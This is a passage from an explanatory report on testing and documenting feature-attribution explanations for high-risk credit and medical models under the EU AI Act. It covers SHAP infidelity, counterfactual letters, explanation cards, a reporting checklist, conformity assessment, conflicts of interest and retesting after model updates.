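| Claim | The attributions predict how far the refusal score falls without certain facts | The model would approve you without the facts named in this letter | Officers who see the attributions accept fewer wrong recommendations |
| Audience | Authorities and the bank's technical staff | Refused applicant | Bank and its loan officers |
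| Metric and settings | Infidelity; exact SHAP values with 0 as reference; replacement value 0; all seven groups of features, weighted equally; average over applicants | Share of letters for which the model approves once the named facts are set to 0; tested with a short and a long account history | Share of wrong recommendations accepted; old applications with known outcomes; 200 wrong recommendations per group |
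| Comparison | Feature ablation: 0.032 | Letter naming only one top-ranked fact: 82.4% | Recommendation without attributions: 40% |
| Result | 0.016 (95% interval: 0.014 to 0.018) | 100%, with no sampling error because the test covers every possible profile | 30%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval: 1 to 19) |
| Limit | 0.091 for the 176 applicants with both problems | Holds only for this version of the model | Decisions by the same officer are related, so the real uncertainty is larger |
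| Place | Technical documentation, with the limit in the instructions for use | Explanation to the applicant, with the test report in the technical documentation | Technical documentation, with the limit in the instructions for use |

The limit in the first column matters more to the bank than the average. For the 176 applicants with both problems, SHAP gives high debt an attribution of 0.40, but removing the debt alone changes nothing. A loan officer who doesn't know this might advise one of them to pay off her debts and reapply, and the model would reject her again.

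An average isn't enough for the applicant's letter, because she needs to know whether her own letter is correct. The provider can run the model on each changed application before sending the letter and withhold the advice if the model still rejects the application. With a larger model, the provider can't test every possible profile, so it should also record which later changes it tried, such as a higher age or income.

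The third claim is the weakest because its interval only just excludes zero and was calculated as if all the decisions were independent. A careful provider would write that the trial suggests a benefit, and would run a larger trial before relying on that result.

### Explanation cards

Few applicants could use such a file, and a doctor or loan officer has little time to read one. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which give these readers the explanation together with its limits. Each card is written for one explanation method and one kind of reader. The provider can produce cards automatically by inserting computed values into a text template.

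The loan card is for the applicant in the German credit data who could get approval by saving 100 Deutschmarks. It gives this advice and lists which changes would leave the approval intact and which might not. It also describes similar people. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are also refused and get the same advice.

The provider reads these ranges off the decision tree. The tree sorts applicants into end points, called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same decision. The model therefore approves every profile in the leaf that contains the suggested profile. To find the similar applicants, the provider shifts the region covered by this leaf back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the refused applicant's leaf. The model refuses everyone in the overlap now and would approve them all after the same change.

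Another card, for a model that predicts income, gives someone with a bachelor's degree the advice to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice holds only if she does not go beyond a master's. Few people would guess that a doctorate could undo the result, and she could not have learned this from the counterfactual alone.

The SHAP card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction by the heart disease model. It reports the ranges covered by the 50 most similar patients, for example ages 29 to 62 and a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values with a line that estimates the feature's effect on the prediction. Two dotted lines form an envelope that indicates how far the doctor can trust this estimate. To compute the envelope for age, the provider varies the age of each patient i in the group and leaves everything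 else unchanged:

cᵢ(age) = f(age, patient i's other features) − f(patient i) + φᵢ

Here, f is the model's output and φᵢ is the patient's SHAP value for age. The upper dotted line follows the highest of these curves at each age, and the lower one follows the lowest. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction would change with age only if the envelope between these lines is narrow. In the three-feature loan model, the envelope for high debt would stretch from 0 to 0.80 in a group that includes people with and without missed payments, because high debt adds 0.80 to some scores and nothing to others.

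The envelope is based only on the patients in the group, so a new patient within the same ranges could fall outside it. The card also has no fixed rule for when an envelope is too wide. A provider that wants to use the cards as evidence should set that rule before seeing the plots.

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers comply with Article 13, because the cards help deployers understand the system's output and the limits of the explanation. For Article 86, they suggest that the bank could base its own explanation to the applicant on the provider's card. The case for Article 86 seems stronger, because that article and the cards both concern individual decisions. Instructions for use describe a system in general, so they could include a sample card and explain how to read it. The individual cards would come with the outputs.

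Günther and colleagues leave user testing of the cards to future work. They cite a 2024 study by Peter VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand when they come with a region. This is encouraging for the loan card, but the SHAP card is much more technical, and a doctor could easily mistake its dotted lines for information about the patient's real risk.

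### A reporting checklist and a map of verification methods

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for anyone who reports feature attributions. Four items cover the model and its output, the features, the reference the case was compared with, and the meaning of a feature's "absence". Three more cover the computation, including the axioms the method satisfies and any approximation error. The last three cover a check that the explanation depends on the model, faithfulness and stability metrics, and known weaknesses.

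Their example of a completed checklist is for a credit-risk model with 14 features. The entries include exact SHAP values computed with 1,000 reference samples, an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise of 0.1, and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The whole report fits in one paragraph, so the checklist is not much of a burden.

But the credit example has no stability metric, and it should include at least one according to the checklist's text. It also doesn't state the units of the noise, which matter when one feature is in dollars and another is a ratio. It doesn't give another method's infidelity, so readers can't judge whether 0.012 is good. The checklist has no item for a comparison method or for the person who will rely on the explanation, so the evidence file above includes both.

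*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, from December 2025, starts from the Act's duties for high-risk systems. It divides them into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, to which it assigns 66 verification activities. Some are controls, such as confirming that a document exists and is up to date, and others are tests of how the system behaves. The paper also sorts the activities by whether they concern the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

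The two activities on explainability are the only tests among the eight activities for transparency. In the first, the assessor verifies that the system uses a recognised technique, such as feature attribution, to provide understandable explanations. In the second, the assessor checks whether visual tools highlight the relevant parts of the input. Neither test has a metric or a pass mark, so a provider could arguably pass the first by installing SHAP.

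The paper applies its mapping to a system at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers use SHAP to validate feature contributions, and the records include logs of the explanations shown for review. The case study doesn't report how faithful those explanations are.

An assessor could use the two documents together. The mapping lists explainability as something to test, alongside duties that no attribution report covers, such as letting an operator override the system. The checklist specifies most of what the test report should contain. Both are proposals, and others are expected to add metrics for particular sectors to the mapping.

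### Self-assessment, notified bodies and authorities

Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act, the provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result before the system goes on the market. Under the alternative procedure in Annex VII, a notified body examines the documentation and can demand further tests or carry out its own. According to a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that currently involve notified bodies.

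Products under Annex I, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards skip assessment by a notified body. Under the Act, they can do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, for all of its requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot use this option until a harmonised standard or common specification covers transparency.

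National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. For a bank's credit scoring system, the authority is usually the financial supervisor. These authorities can use the technical documentation, and Article 74 also entitles them to the training, validation and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority.

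The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has more explicit powers over the systems it supervises. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts. It supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models. A résumé-screening tool built this way could therefore fall under the AI Office, but a credit system that a bank provides itself would normally remain with the national authority.

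None of these procedures gives the applicant access to the model. She can complain to an authority, but the authority decides whether anyone examines the model. In most credit cases, then, the first person to judge the provider's evidence will be someone who works for the provider.

### Conflicts of interest

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. When engineers debug a model, everyone wants the explanation to reveal the model's faults. But an applicant who is refused a loan may want to use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to give reasons that are hard to contest.

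The bank or its supplier also has many possible explanations to choose from, because it selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and often the reference data, and many choices are defensible. In German credit data with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A bank could pick the least embarrassing one without telling the applicant anything false. Companies can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

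An outside examiner who can submit applications to the system and see its decisions and explanations can check whether the two are consistent. But Bordt and colleagues argue that she then no longer needs the explanations, because she can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses. Access to the source code and training data would let her check that the explanation software works properly and has sensible settings. It would not help her find the one correct explanation, because in their view a complicated model doesn't have one.

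This argument is convincing for discrimination, and the résumé experiments with language models worked this way. It is less convincing for the duty to explain, because an authority may have to find out whether a bank gave an applicant the true reasons for refusing her, and it can do that only by examining the explanation. The lack of a single correct explanation also matters less if the bank makes a definite claim in its letter, such as that the model would have approved her without the debt, because that claim is either true or false. Bordt and colleagues wrote three years before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, about a draft of the AI Act that had no Article 86.

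They also treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, on the grounds that their interests usually align. In the loan case, their interests align only partly. The software company wants to sell its tool, but the bank owes the applicant the explanation and can get into legal trouble if the tool is wrong. The bank therefore has a reason to test the tool before buying it, and as the system's user, it can at least run its own test applications.

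Providers would have less room to pick favourable results if they had to declare their metrics in advance. Suppose a provider can choose among four values of k and three replacement values, and each of the 12 combinations has a 20% chance of producing a score above 0.9. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds 0.9 would be

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

The results would be correlated in practice, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of 12 scores would still make the explanations look better than they are. If the provider deposits its test plan with a third party beforehand, an auditor can compare the plan with the report. The provider could still plan a test that its method is almost certain to pass, such as infidelity with Shapley-weighted perturbations for SHAP.

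An examiner with independent access can avoid this by choosing her own metric, settings and applicants. She can also check whether the reported figures are true. This takes time and expertise, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could fully retrace the work of a large development team. Checking a sample of letters takes much less work, because the examiner runs the model only once for each counterfactual. Applicants could also pool their decisions and explanations, although they would see only the cases the bank had already decided.

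Neither measure determines which of 100 correct counterfactuals the bank should give the applicant. The bank could commit in advance to a selection rule, such as choosing the one with the fewest changes, all of them to things she can realistically influence. An examiner could then check whether her letter followed the rule.

### Testing again after an update

Even if a new version of a model is as accurate as the old one, a provider can't assume that the old explainability scores still apply. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even where they agreed. In a simple experiment with the German credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from a gradient-boosted tree, and fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression. Retraining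 the same kind of model would probably change the explanations less than switching to a different kind.

A model update can make earlier advice to applicants wrong. An applicant may save for two years because of a letter from the bank, then find that a new model now decides on her application. Before releasing an update, the provider could test the advice from recent letters on the new model and tell the bank which letters are no longer accurate. The bank would then have to decide whether to honour the old advice or warn the applicants.

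Data drift, a change in the data a system receives, can alter a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a recession raises the share of refused applicants with both high debt and a missed payment from 17.6% to 30%. The average infidelity in the evidence file would rise from 0.016 to 0.027, even though no individual explanation became less accurate. The provider can recognise the cause if it reports this group separately.

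*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers reassess their systems after model updates, data drift or changes in how deployers use them. The Act already requires the technical documentation to include a plan for monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on the market. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on this plan, including a voluntary template. A provider could list in the plan which explanation tests it will repeat and what will trigger them, such as a new model version or a set amount of drift.

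A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, and it ends the exemption for systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply. This gives providers a reason to leave old models unchanged, even when the pool of applicants changes and the explanations need testing again.
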